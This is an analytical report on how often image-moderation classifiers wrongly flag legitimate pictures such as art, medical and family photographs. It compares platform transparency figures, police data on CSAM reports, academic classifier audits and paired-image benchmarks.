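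Such a bound applies only to the mix of images sampled. If one upload in 10,000 is a medical photograph, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none about three times in four. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 30, and if the classifier flagged none of them, the bound for medical photographs would still be about 10%. Researchers could tighten it by sampling medical photographs separately. If the classifier wrongly flagged none of 300, the bound would fall to 1%. Researchers would have to obtain the photographs lawfully, however, and to test recall they would also face legal limits on holding abusive ones.

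According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff sample the content the company acted on, label each item as violating or not, and estimate precision with a 95% range. Two people may label the same item, and a third may settle disagreements. This protects against careless labelling, but it doesn't help when all the labellers lack the context they need.

Wrong removals are more common than appeals alone would suggest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts precision for that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which Meta summarized as about one wrong removal in ten. In the European Union in the first half of that year, Meta restored only 4.1% of the items its automated tools acted on. The comparison is rough because the periods and regions differ, and the precision figure, which is based on a sample, includes decisions by people. Still, it suggests that a large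 share of wrongly removed content is never restored.

### The figures that companies publish

Meta also calculates its mistakes as a share of everything users post. By that measure, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in the third quarter of 2025. Since nearly all content is acceptable, this is close to a true false positive rate for Meta's enforcement as a whole, and closer than any other published figure. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* puts the same mistakes at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, or nearly 53 million in total.

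Meta reports that precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. These averages cover spam, insults and fraud as well as images, so precision for nudity or child safety may be very different. They can also hide short periods of very bad performance. A bug late in 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

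The improvement may not come only from better judgment. Meta relaxed several of its rules in January 2025, and a company that removes less will usually make fewer wrong removals. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, cites an estimate that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the European Union by 74% during 2025. If the cases Meta stopped acting on were mainly doubtful ones, precision would also rise, even with the same classifiers.

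TikTok's numbers look better, but they are hard to compare with Meta's. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Accuracy normally counts all correct decisions, including leaving acceptable items alone, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate in the opening example. For the second half of the year, Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". That resembles precision, but its meaning depends on who confirmed the decisions.

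TikTok's reinstatements suggest a higher error rate. It removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% implied by the confirmed share. If TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads, as it reported, about one upload in 4,200 was removed and later reinstated.

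The Digital Services Act was meant to make such numbers comparable, but the Danish centre found that they still are not. In the first standardised reports, for the second half of 2025, Facebook put 70% of its moderation decisions in an unclear "other" category and Instagram put 49% there. Maynard, who combined the reports of 33 services in a public dashboard, describes tables that break down the required measures of automated accuracy by service and language. Language is irrelevant to an image such as a photograph of a rash, so a breakdown by type of image would be far more useful here.

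### The figures for child abuse material

The Commission's scanning review is useful here because it covers only CSAM. Google's error ratio for hash matching fell from 1.14% in 2023 (18 errors) to 0.54% in 2024 (10 errors in 1,834 flags). Chance collisions between fingerprints probably explain very few of these errors. At the rate of one mistake in 50 billion estimated for PhotoDNA, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion images to make 18 such mistakes, more than 75 times what Microsoft processed worldwide in 2023. Wrong entries in the hash lists, or disagreements between reviewers about what counts as CSAM, seem more likely causes.

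A comparable number for Google's classifier would be much more informative about photographs like the fathers'. Google should be able to produce one, since its staff review these flags before the company reports anything, but its latest transparency data don't include one. The 99.57% in Brooks's account of late 2025 is the share of reported content that automated systems found, and it would be just as high if many of the findings were wrong.

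Even a low error rate can affect many people at this scale. In the first half of 2022, Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over CSAM, according to Jasper. The actual error rate is unknown, but if one suspension in 1,000 was a mistake, that would be about 270 people in six months. In the European data for 2024, Google reported 503 accounts for sending CSAM and reinstated 19 after appeals. That ratio of nearly 4% is about seven times the share of hash matches that Google's reviewers rejected. However, some of the 19 reinstatements may follow earlier suspensions, and Google did not give the Commission its reasons for them.

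Yubo is the only company whose reported error rate covers a system that detects new material. Its moderators took no action on 20% of automatic flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. These rates make hash matching look much more reliable than detection of new abuse. However, 3,742 of the 4,484 cases that Yubo identified in 2024 concerned adults soliciting children, so the rate probably reflects chat messages more than photographs. Microsoft reversed its decisions on 34 items but considered its data insufficient to calculate a rate.

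The published rates use many different denominators, so they are best read side by side. The TikTok rate is calculated from TikTok's counts, and the Facebook and Instagram rates are 100% minus precision.

| What the figure covers | Rate | Divided by | What counts as an error | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Google, known CSAM, EU, 2024 | 0.54% | Automatic flags | Reviewers did not confirm the match | European Commission |
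| Meta, CSAM, EU, 2024 | 0.12% | Items Meta acted on | Meta reversed its decision | European Commission |
| Yubo, new CSAM and grooming, 2024 | 13% | Automatic flags | Moderators took no action | European Commission |
| Facebook and Instagram, automated actions, EU, first half of 2025 | 4.1% | Automated actions | Meta later restored the item | Meta |
| Facebook, all rules, worldwide, mid-2026 | about 9% | Removals | Staff judged a sampled item acceptable | Meta |
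| Instagram, all rules, worldwide, mid-2026 | about 8% | Removals | Staff judged a sampled item acceptable | Meta |
| TikTok videos, worldwide, late 2025 | 4.8% | Removals | TikTok reinstated the video | Business Cafe |

Meta has both the lowest rate in the table and one of the highest. Its 0.12% rate for CSAM depends on users appealing, whereas the 8% and 9% rates come from samples. Hash matching may also explain part of the gap, but it's impossible to tell how much from these figures because Meta did not report errors separately for each technology.

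### "Not criminal" and "wrongly flagged"

Companies' reports reach police forces through NCMEC, and the police's judgments seem to be an independent check. In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports and judged 99,375 (48%) not criminally relevant. Critics of scanning often cite a figure of about 80% from the Swiss federal police, usually without the underlying counts.

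The Irish figures are older but more detailed. NCMEC made 4,192 referrals to the Irish police (EDRi, 2023). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the figures for 2020, reported that police confirmed 852 (20%) as CSAM and found that 471 (11%) were not. About two thirds of the referrals fell into neither group, so the 20% confirmation rate does not mean that 80% of the flags were wrong.

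A report may not lead to a prosecution even when the flag was right. The company may have applied American law or its own rules to an image that is legal in the user's country. Sweden told the Commission that not all the reports it receives concern crimes under Swedish law. Other reports describe real abuse but contain too little information to identify a suspect. Several reports may also concern the same user and become one case. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but the difference of 8,821 should not be treated as a count of legitimate images flagged by mistake.

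Police also count reports, while a classifier's error rate is measured per image. One report may contain dozens of files or none. Of about 951,000 reports concerning the European Union in 2024, some 106,000 were about grooming, where the evidence is often a conversation rather than an image. Counting rules can also change. Belgium's total fell from 11,910 in 2023 to 4,284 in 2024, largely or entirely because it began to count only reports that police could act on.

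EDRi's examples of false positives mix different kinds of cases. Flagging a picture of a naked child on a beach may well be a context error. EDRi also includes sexual pictures that teenagers voluntarily send each other. If a service prohibits all sexual images of minors, its classifier is right to flag these, and the objection is to the rule or to the involvement of the police.

Police figures can also make a classifier look better than it is. They leave out innocent pictures that a company's reviewers rejected before reporting. And if officers sort the reports before anyone has spoken to the parent, they may class a parent's photograph of a rash as criminal. The Irish 11% is probably the closest of these figures to a rate of wrongful flags, because the police judged the material itself. But it is a share of reports that had already passed through the companies' checks, and it doesn't separate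 errors caused by missing context from other mistakes.

### Meta's 13%

Meta's statement that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than people is hard to interpret. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the fullest version, which Meta gave to the Guardian in November. In it, Meta attributes the result to its "latest tests" and describes it as an average for mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content". Meta also reported a 10% rise in violations found, which suggests that the tools did not reduce mistakes simply by removing less. But Meta has not published the number of mistakes, the number of decisions tested or the range of uncertainty. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or includes violations that the tools missed.

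Even if the word means only wrongful removals, the statement can be read in two ways. Suppose human moderators remove 1,000 items and 90 of those removals are wrong, in line with Facebook's overall precision of 91%. The new tools find 10% more violations, so they make 1,001 correct removals instead of 910. If the number of wrongful removals falls by 13%, it drops from 90 to about 78, and precision rises to 92.7%. If instead the *share* of removals that are wrong falls by 13%, from 9% to 7.8%, the number of wrongful removals drops only from 90 to about 85, a much smaller gain than most readers would take from the statement.

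A measured error rate also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only if it consistently outperforms current methods. For the 13% figure, the experienced reviewers presumably supplied the correct answers and ordinary moderators were the baseline, but Meta has not said so. If the experienced reviewers saw only the post, a model that repeated their errors would be scored as correct.

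The training data could have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that some of these were decisions on appeals. Those decisions could help the models account for context, because users may have explained in their appeals why a picture was harmless, but they won't help much if the reviewers ignored the explanations.

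The comparison with people also leaves out most of the relevant decisions, because automated tools made about 92% of Instagram's nudity removals in Europe in the first half of 2025. If Meta had replaced only the human decisions, and people and the older tools were equally error-prone, a 13% improvement would have reduced wrongful nudity removals by about 1%. The gain could be much larger if the new models also replaced the older classifiers, but then it would be more useful to compare them with those classifiers.

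Progress may vary widely between policy areas. Meta says that in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If that result still holds and counts towards the average, the other areas together must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse. Meta gives no figure for nudity in art, medical images or family photographs.

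Employees have told reporters that the new systems still remove harmless posts and struggle with nuance. These reports are consistent with Meta's claim that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, since they could do so and still make millions, but the reports don't show whether the 13% is right. To reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 9% to 7.8%, Meta would need to check roughly 9,000 removals by people and as many by the new tools, which is easy for a company that removes millions of items. The same check would be much harder for breast-examination guides, because an ordinary random sample would contain very few of them.

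## Which legitimate images are flagged most

To find out which legitimate images a classifier flags most, researchers have to collect images of each kind and count the flags. The most detailed audits date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them tested free models rather than the systems that large platforms run. Their exact rates are out of date, but the audits still help identify which kinds of images are wrongly flagged.

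Standard test sets had hidden the problem. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) compared six networks on three public collections. On the collection that divides images only into "safe" and "adult", the best network was 99.1% accurate, and the embedding filter built into Stable Diffusion was 94% accurate without any training on that collection. The differences between models had become so small that the paper recommended a finer-grained test. It also found that the collections define labels differently. One includes explicit nudity under "sexy", along with bikinis and lingerie, while another leaves explicit nudity out of that category.

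### Nudes in art

Riccio and colleagues built a finer test of this kind for art. Their 143 censored artworks came from Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art from social media. Almost 80 artists had given the group pictures that platforms, most often Instagram, took down between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from 15 Reddit forums. They chose recent Reddit posts so that the classifiers were unlikely to have seen the images in training.

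They tested three classifiers: NudeNet, which is open source; OpenNSFW2, which is based on Yahoo's model; and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble released. The last row of the table shows their later experiment with CLIP.

| Model | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
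| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

The two art columns are false positive rates if one accepts the researchers' assumption that every artistic nude is acceptable.

The censored works are a biased sample of contemporary art, because a platform had already removed every one of them and the artist had to know about the campaign and submit the picture. Nudes that Instagram left up are missing. If Instagram's software resembles the three classifiers, this selection raises the rates at which the classifiers flag these works. Riccio and colleagues thought the resemblance likely, citing *A Comparative Study of Tools for Explicit Content Detection in Images*, which found that existing tools had not really solved the task. The WikiArt rates may understate the risk for new work, because some of those paintings are famous and the classifiers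 may have been trained on them. An artist who posts a new nude probably faces a risk between the two sets of rates, but its size can't be determined from either collection.

Private Detector flagged the least art of the three image-only classifiers, but it also missed 28% of the pornography, whereas NudeNet missed only 4%. The two models flagged nearly the same share of the WikiArt nudes, so Private Detector's higher miss rate came with almost no benefit there. It did flag fewer of the censored artworks, but an operator can make almost any classifier flag fewer works by raising its threshold.

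Subtracting the percentage of art flagged from the percentage of pornography flagged gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two apart, rather than how lenient it is. A model that flags pictures at random scores about zero however strict it is, and a perfect one scores 100. On the censored art, NudeNet scores 61, Private Detector 51 and OpenNSFW2 47. Riccio and colleagues also concluded, without this calculation, that Private Detector is simply more permissive towards nudity.

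After further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all three classifiers passed only about 60% of the censored art, but the training affected them differently. NudeNet hardly changed. OpenNSFW2's false positive rate on the censored works fell from 48% to 42%, while Private Detector's nearly doubled, from 21.5% to 42%.

A likely explanation is that the models learned to tell paintings from photographs. The acceptable training pictures came from an art collection and the unacceptable ones from Reddit, and two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Riccio and colleagues did not test this, though they mention artistic medium as one possible reason why the censored works fared worse than the WikiArt nudes. OpenNSFW2 also flagged 51% of the WikiArt female nudes made before 1800 but only 21% of those made since 2000, as one would expect if it reacts to realistic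 painting.

Using the researchers' ten phrases, CLIP wrongly flagged about 19 fewer of every 100 censored artworks than NudeNet did and 6 fewer of every 100 WikiArt nudes, but it missed 13 more of every 100 pornographic images.

By the subtraction measure, CLIP scores higher than NudeNet on the censored art, 68 to 61, but lower on the WikiArt nudes, 81 to 88. So part of its advantage comes from being more lenient. The researchers found no pictures of intercourse among the pornography it missed. Most showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, which CLIP apparently classified as art. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the service. On a site with twenty pornographic uploads for every artistic nude, CLIP would let through many more pornographic pictures than it would save artworks.

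Some of these flags may not be mistakes. Bluesky's rule for its nudity label, which Majumdar and colleagues reproduce, includes "artistic, photographic, or editorial nudity", so a classifier that flags a life drawing under this rule is correct. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found the label on fine art photography, life drawing and naturism as well as on casual selfies. Many of the censored works are photographs, and Meta's exception for real-world paintings and sculptures doesn't obviously protect a photograph of a naked model. An unknown part of the 21.5–47.9% therefore reflects disagreement about the rules rather than classifier error.

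A clearer case comes from August 2025, when Meta's software flagged a nude sculpture as pornographic, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation System Censors Artistic Nude Content by Sculptor Jago* (2025). Meta makes an exception for sculptures, so this looks like a context error. Disputes have continued since then, and Dawson (2026) reports in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* on a case brought by Emma Shapiro, one of the artists in Don't Delete Art. Neither case shows how many artworks Meta's current systems classify correctly.

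### People in everyday scenes

Nudity classifiers can flag pictures that contain no nudity. Leu and colleagues ran the three classifiers they studied, as the developers supplied them, on two sets of pictures showing people: 11,106 captioned pictures from the web and 11,628 everyday scenes from MSCOCO. Annotators had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in the web pictures. As a control, the researchers used 11,685 pictures with no people in them.

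Two of the classifiers are the convolutional network and the Stable Diffusion filter already described. The third comes from LAION, an organisation that compiles large open image collections, and passes CLIP's embedding of a picture through a small trained network. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | MSCOCO | Web pictures | Women, web | Men, web |
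|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional network | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| LAION classifier | 0.009 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The published table lists the convolutional network's rate on the control pictures as 0.397%, but the model flagged only ten of them, or 0.09%. The two rates seem to be in each other's columns. With that corrected, this model too flags pictures of people several times as often as pictures of landscapes and objects.

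LAION's classifier shows the effect most strongly. It flagged only one picture without people, but 834 of the web pictures with people. Pictures of women made up 36% of the web set but about 94% of the classifier's false positives, calculated from the published rates. Many of the flagged women were playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The classifier flagged few men, and the researchers describe many of them as feminine or gender-nonconforming in appearance.

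To see what triggered the flags, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of a picture and watched how the score changed. With LAION's classifier, the face mattered most in nearly every picture they examined. In one, the model responded to a woman's face although a man beside her was showing far more skin. For the convolutional network, they used a different method, and it highlighted faces, hands and people eating.

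The 18.5% figure should be treated with some caution. The researchers counted every picture in the collection as safe, but they note that some of the flagged ones had a more sexually explicit tone. The web collection was also filtered fairly loosely, and its pictures of women may include more glamour shots than its pictures of men. On MSCOCO the gap is smaller, but LAION's classifier still flagged 5.1% of the pictures of women and 0.8% of those of men. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged the two at almost the same rate on MSCOCO, so the gap is not inevitable.

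All three classifiers flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin, in both collections. The largest difference was again for LAION's classifier on web pictures, which flagged 8.4% of those showing people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those showing people with darker skin. Only 1,048 of the web pictures showed people with darker skin, so the 1.9% is based on about 20 flagged pictures. The comparison also doesn't control for gender, so a different proportion of women in the two groups could explain some of the difference.

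The models flagged younger people more often than older adults, but the age group flagged most varied by model. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64. LAION's classifier flagged only 1.2% of the children but 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29. The convolutional network flagged about 1% of each group. A parent's chance of a false alarm could therefore depend heavily on which free model a website's developers chose.

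Leu and colleagues did not measure how much pornography the classifiers miss, because they knew of no reliable labelled collection and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Without that figure, it is unclear whether LAION's classifier is poor at telling pornography from other images or just uses a strict threshold. A false positive rate can be misleading by itself, as the comparison of Private Detector with NudeNet shows. The gender gap is harder to dismiss because the same threshold applied to everyone, but a full comparison would also need to measure how much sexual material featuring men and women the model catches.

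Most of these false positives, such as the flags on women eating, are errors of perception. The flagged pictures of unclothed babies are much closer to context errors, like the photograph of a rash. The audit shows that false positives affect some people much more than others, but it contains only a few context errors and gives no count of them.

### Breast examinations and pregnancy

Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes how two journalists working for the Guardian, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, used hundreds of photographs of men and women to test tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The photographs showed people in underwear, people exercising, and medical examinations with partial nudity.

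A US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a clinical breast examination got the highest possible rating from Google's tool for "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's tool classified the photograph as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". A picture of a pregnant belly also got Google's top rating, and Microsoft's tool classified it as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

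Amazon's label may accurately describe a bare breast. The company told the journalists that its tool returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide whether a picture is appropriate. If a customer removes every picture with that label, the customer's rule causes the context error. Microsoft's output, however, is itself wrong because it describes a medical demonstration as sexual.

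Mauro also photographed himself. Bare-chested and in long trousers, he scored below 22% for raciness on Microsoft's tool. He scored 97% when he wore a bra and 99% when he held it beside him. Visible skin can't explain the increase, since wearing the bra covered some of it. The test involved only one man and one garment, but it was controlled enough to suggest that the tool had learned to associate bras with sex. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm* recounts the trial as an example of what reporters can learn by testing a system from outside.

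A related experiment on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, provides weaker evidence. A post showing two women in underwear got eight views in an hour, while one showing two men got 655. Microsoft's tool had rated the women's picture 96% racy and the men's 14%. The difference is suggestive, but views vary for many reasons, and the Pulitzer Center has no confirmation from LinkedIn that it used this tool to rank posts.

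The investigation shows that three leading companies' tools made these mistakes, but not how often. The journalists chose the pictures and published striking examples without reporting how many medical photographs they tried or what share each tool flagged. They also did not test how much pornography the tools caught. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women, but the article gives no numbers for that claim. The tests became harder to repeat during the investigation because Microsoft replaced its public upload page with a service that required an account and some programming.

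### What later tests of commercial services add

A repeat test on the same images is good reason not to assume that the 2023 results still hold. In HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest contributor describes running 552 pictures through Google's moderation tool in February 2025 and again a year later. Three were deliberately sensitive and the other 549 were harmless. False positives rose from 15 to 435, or from about 3% of the harmless pictures to 79%. The tool caught two of the three sensitive pictures in the first run but only one in the second.

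Most of the new errors were ratings for raciness, and the harmless pictures appear to have been mainly of mice, which makes this a bizarre error of perception. The test counted a picture as flagged if Google rated it at least "possible" in any of five categories, including "medical". A stricter threshold might have removed most of the errors. Because the pictures were so alike, a single change in how the tool handled mice could also account for nearly all the errors. But the filter went from sending 3% of pictures to human reviewers to sending nearly 80%, even though the customer had changed nothing.

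Dataconomy's *What AI really sees in teen photos* (2025) reports a much larger count. Family Orbit, a software vendor, ran 130,194 pictures of the kind teenagers share through Amazon's moderation model, which flagged 18,103 of them, or 14%. This can't be read as a false positive rate, because nobody is reported to have checked which flags were right, and some of the pictures may well have been sexual or violent.

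Commercial services can also appear very accurate on harmless pictures because they flag so few pictures overall. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested tools from OpenAI, Baidu and Alibaba on groups of pictures that are harmless individually but may be harmful together. The tools wrongly flagged only 3.5% to 4.9% of the safe groups, but caught only 10% to 22% of the unsafe ones. The task is unusually hard by design, so these rates are weak evidence of how the tools perform on single photographs. The study's own model performed worst on sexual content and gore, partly because mannequins, red liquids and anatomical material can pass for art, food or medicine. Training a model to treat medical settings as legitimate carries some risk that it will miss harmful pictures.

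Image editors are stricter. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found that Gemini's editing system accepted 65% of safe pictures in the sexual category and GPT's accepted 60%. GPT also accepted only 66% of safe pictures in the hate category. Both systems accepted far fewer of the unsafe sexual pictures (24% for Gemini and 15% for GPT), whereas GPT accepted slightly more of the unsafe hateful pictures than of the safe ones. These systems also respond to the edit that the user requests, so a refusal doesn't depend on the picture alone.

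*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing exceptions for legitimate images. The researchers described pictures by attributes, such as exposed genitals or a medical setting, and derived the right answer from whichever policy was in force. One policy permits nudity only for medical or educational purposes. Many models did better on nudity and violence than on categories such as privacy, regulated goods and brand safety, where the relevant detail is often small. But the results combine all the pictures in each risk category, so they don't include a separate rate for sculptures or breast examinations.

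### Breastfeeding, surgery, sex education and atrocities

None of these audits reports a separate error rate for breastfeeding, skin conditions, surgery, sex education or the documentation of atrocities. For several of these categories, the available evidence is individual cases.

Pictures of breastfeeding have caused disputes with social media companies for more than a decade. The Pulitzer Center reports that Instagram sometimes removed pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, or kept them out of its recommendations. The journalists ran some of Wood's photographs through the three commercial tools, which rated them as racy, nudity or explicitly sexual. The journalists don't say how many photographs they tried or which ones showed breastfeeding. Wood now hides nipples before posting, so any later count of removals would miss the pictures that Wood no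 longer dares to post uncensored.

Pinsof and York (2026) write in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* that merely discussing abortion care, prescription medicines or one's own medical experience can also lead to removals and account restrictions on Meta's platforms. These reports cover posts in general, and the text may be what triggers enforcement. They make it plausible that illustrated sex education is removed or restricted too, but they don't show how an image classifier treats an anatomical diagram.

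Some evidence on images of injury and death comes from the standard sets of disturbing and pleasant pictures that psychology researchers use to study emotion. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked vision-language models to predict how viewers would feel about these pictures, and the safety filters on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked some of them. GPT-4.1's filter blocked only nudity and erotic scenes, while Gemini's also blocked corpses, accident victims, severe wounds and predators eating their prey.

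The same filters could block similar pictures from a surgeon or a war-crimes investigator. They blocked the study's pictures even though its purpose was legitimate, but they may have been applying a rule against extreme gore regardless of purpose, in which case the objection is to the rule. The researchers were not trying to measure false positives and had no matching set of forbidden pictures. A proper test would need photographs from hospitals, news agencies and human rights archives, together with similar ones that people had posted to shock or to celebrate violence.

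### How concentrated the errors are

False positives are heavily concentrated in certain kinds of picture. The best evidence comes from comparing one model's rates across different kinds, because differences between models may only reflect their thresholds. LAION's classifier flagged pictures of women from the web about 2,000 times as often as pictures without people. For the convolutional network the ratio was about 15, and the Stable Diffusion filter flagged children about eight times as often as pictures without people. The 2,000 figure is uncertain because LAION's classifier flagged only one picture without people, but if it had flagged ten, the ratio would still be about 200.

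The evidence on context errors is good only for art. OpenNSFW2 flagged more than a third of the WikiArt nudes, and no large service could flag a third of everything its users upload. Medical pictures probably have high error rates too, given how the three commercial tools handled the breast examination, but a few published examples aren't enough to estimate those rates.

The models agree much less about individual pictures. Among the 143 censored works, Riccio and colleagues found only five that all three classifiers flagged and 55 that all three passed. The classifiers disagreed about the other 83. If each had flagged works at its own rate, independently of the others, all three would have flagged about five of the same works, so unanimous flags were no more common in this set than expected by chance.

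All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, whereas about seven would be expected by chance, so some paintings are difficult for all three models. In the censored set, the works that all three flagged tended to have the body near the centre and little else around it. Of the 81 WikiArt pictures, 93% showed at least one woman, but the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones. Eleven of the 81 were by Zinaida Serebriakova, who had only 53 works in the collection. Amedeo Modigliani had 54 works there, and all three classifiers flagged only three of them.

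The researchers take this as evidence that classifiers flag certain styles more than others. They may be right, but they singled out Serebriakova after seeing the results, and she may have chosen more realistic poses than Modigliani. For an artist whose style is flagged less often, the result depends heavily on which classifier a platform uses. A platform that replaced OpenNSFW2 with NudeNet would flag far fewer nudes overall, but it could start removing some that its users had posted for years.

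## Tests in which only the context changes

The audits of art could not isolate the effect of purpose, because the nudes and the pornography also differed in medium and pose. A proper test of context needs cases that differ only in the fact that makes one of them acceptable. Since 2025, researchers have published several collections that nearly meet this standard.

### Why ordinary test sets say little about context

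Some test sets are too easy to reveal context-blind false positives. PASS is a collection of about 1.44 million pictures chosen to exclude people. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) used 11,685 of these pictures as a control when comparing their child-safety filter with other systems. All the systems correctly passed about 99% of them. But PASS contains no pictures of human skin, so a system could do this well and still flag every photograph of a rash.

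The same systems differ greatly on harder pictures. Panchal and colleagues also tested them on the 683 unsafe and 371 safe pictures in the sexual category of UnsafeBench. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| System | Unsafe pictures flagged | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| FalconsAI | 41% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 25% |
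| Adam-ViT | 68% | 29% |
| KidsNanny | 89% | 33% |
| NudeNet | 78% | 51% |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 94% | about 90% |

LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma-2 are guard models, and KidsNanny combines an image classifier with a language model that reads any text in the picture. The other four are image-only NSFW classifiers. ShieldGemma-2's published figures are slightly inconsistent, so its false positive rate could be from 88% to 93%. Its false positive rate on PASS was about 1%.

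The safe pictures in *UnsafeBench* are difficult because they all came up in searches for unsafe content. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched a huge index of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones with 158 phrases describing such content, and the 12,932 results were then sorted by hand into safe and unsafe. No reason was recorded for calling a picture safe, so if a system flags one, nobody can tell from the label whether it missed a medical setting, mistook a swimsuit for nudity or applied a stricter rule.

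The share of unsafe pictures in a test also distorts the scores. About 65% of the pictures in the sexual category are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have 65% precision and 100% recall. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which would be 78.6% for this program. Four of the seven systems in the table score lower. ShieldGemma-2's reported accuracy is 64.8%, exactly the same as this program's would be. On live traffic where one picture in 1,000 breaks the rule, the program's F1 score would be 0.2%.

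The same model can get quite different scores on the same category. Panchal and colleagues measured an F1 of 76.7% for ShieldGemma-2, whereas its developers had reported 64.2%. Differences in the threshold, prompt wording or test images may explain the gap.

### Changing one detail in an image

*SafetyPairs*, which researchers at Apple and Georgia Tech published in October 2025, takes a more controlled approach and makes each pair of images in five steps.

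1. They start with an unsafe image, the written policy that it breaks and a short explanation of what is wrong with it. All three come from the data behind LlavaGuard.
2. GPT-4o describes the image and writes a short instruction for removing the offending feature while leaving the rest alone.
3. An image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, carries out the instruction four times, with a different random starting point each time.
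4. GPT-4o writes about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same, then answers them for each edited image. A single wrong answer rejects the edit. In one case the editor had needlessly changed the appearance of a flag.
5. The researchers look at the surviving images themselves and discard those that don't match the instruction.

The questions in the fourth step are about concrete things anyone can see. The researchers don't ask GPT-4o whether the edited image is safe, because they expect models to get that judgment wrong. The automatic check rejected 72% of edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% of attempts passed both checks. The final set has 1,510 pairs.

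The models then received one image at a time with the policy and had to say whether the image was safe. None exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best result the researchers list for the pairs is 73%, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B. The pairs remained harder than ordinary LlavaGuard images when the researchers varied the thresholds of four open models, so badly chosen thresholds don't explain the low scores.

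The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful, but it has an important limitation for studying context. The researchers give blood and weapons as typical reasons an image is unsafe, and their edits mostly remove such things. Once the blood is gone, the image no longer shows what the policy forbids. A model that still flags it has misread the image or the policy, rather than overlooked a legitimate purpose. A strict test of context would keep the same content and change the setting, for example by turning the bedroom around a bare body into a clinic.

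### Scoring by the pair

Researchers can score matched pairs by giving a model credit only when it judges both images correctly. A model can fail by calling both images safe, calling both unsafe, or swapping the two labels. A model that flags everything or nothing gets half the images right but none of the pairs. Guessing each image by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of images that a model judges correctly, *c* the share of pairs with both answers right, and *w* the share with both wrong. Every other pair contributes one right answer out of two, so

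a = c + (1 − c − w)/2, which gives c = 2a − 1 + w.

Gemma 3 4B classified 73% of the images correctly, so it must have got at least 46% of the pairs right. The true figure is probably only a little higher, since pairs with both verdicts reversed were the rarest kind of error. GPT-4o's 63% accuracy implies a pair score of at least 26%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

By the same equation, the percentage of unsafe images flagged minus the percentage of safe images flagged equals *c* − *w* on matched pairs. This is the subtraction used earlier for art.

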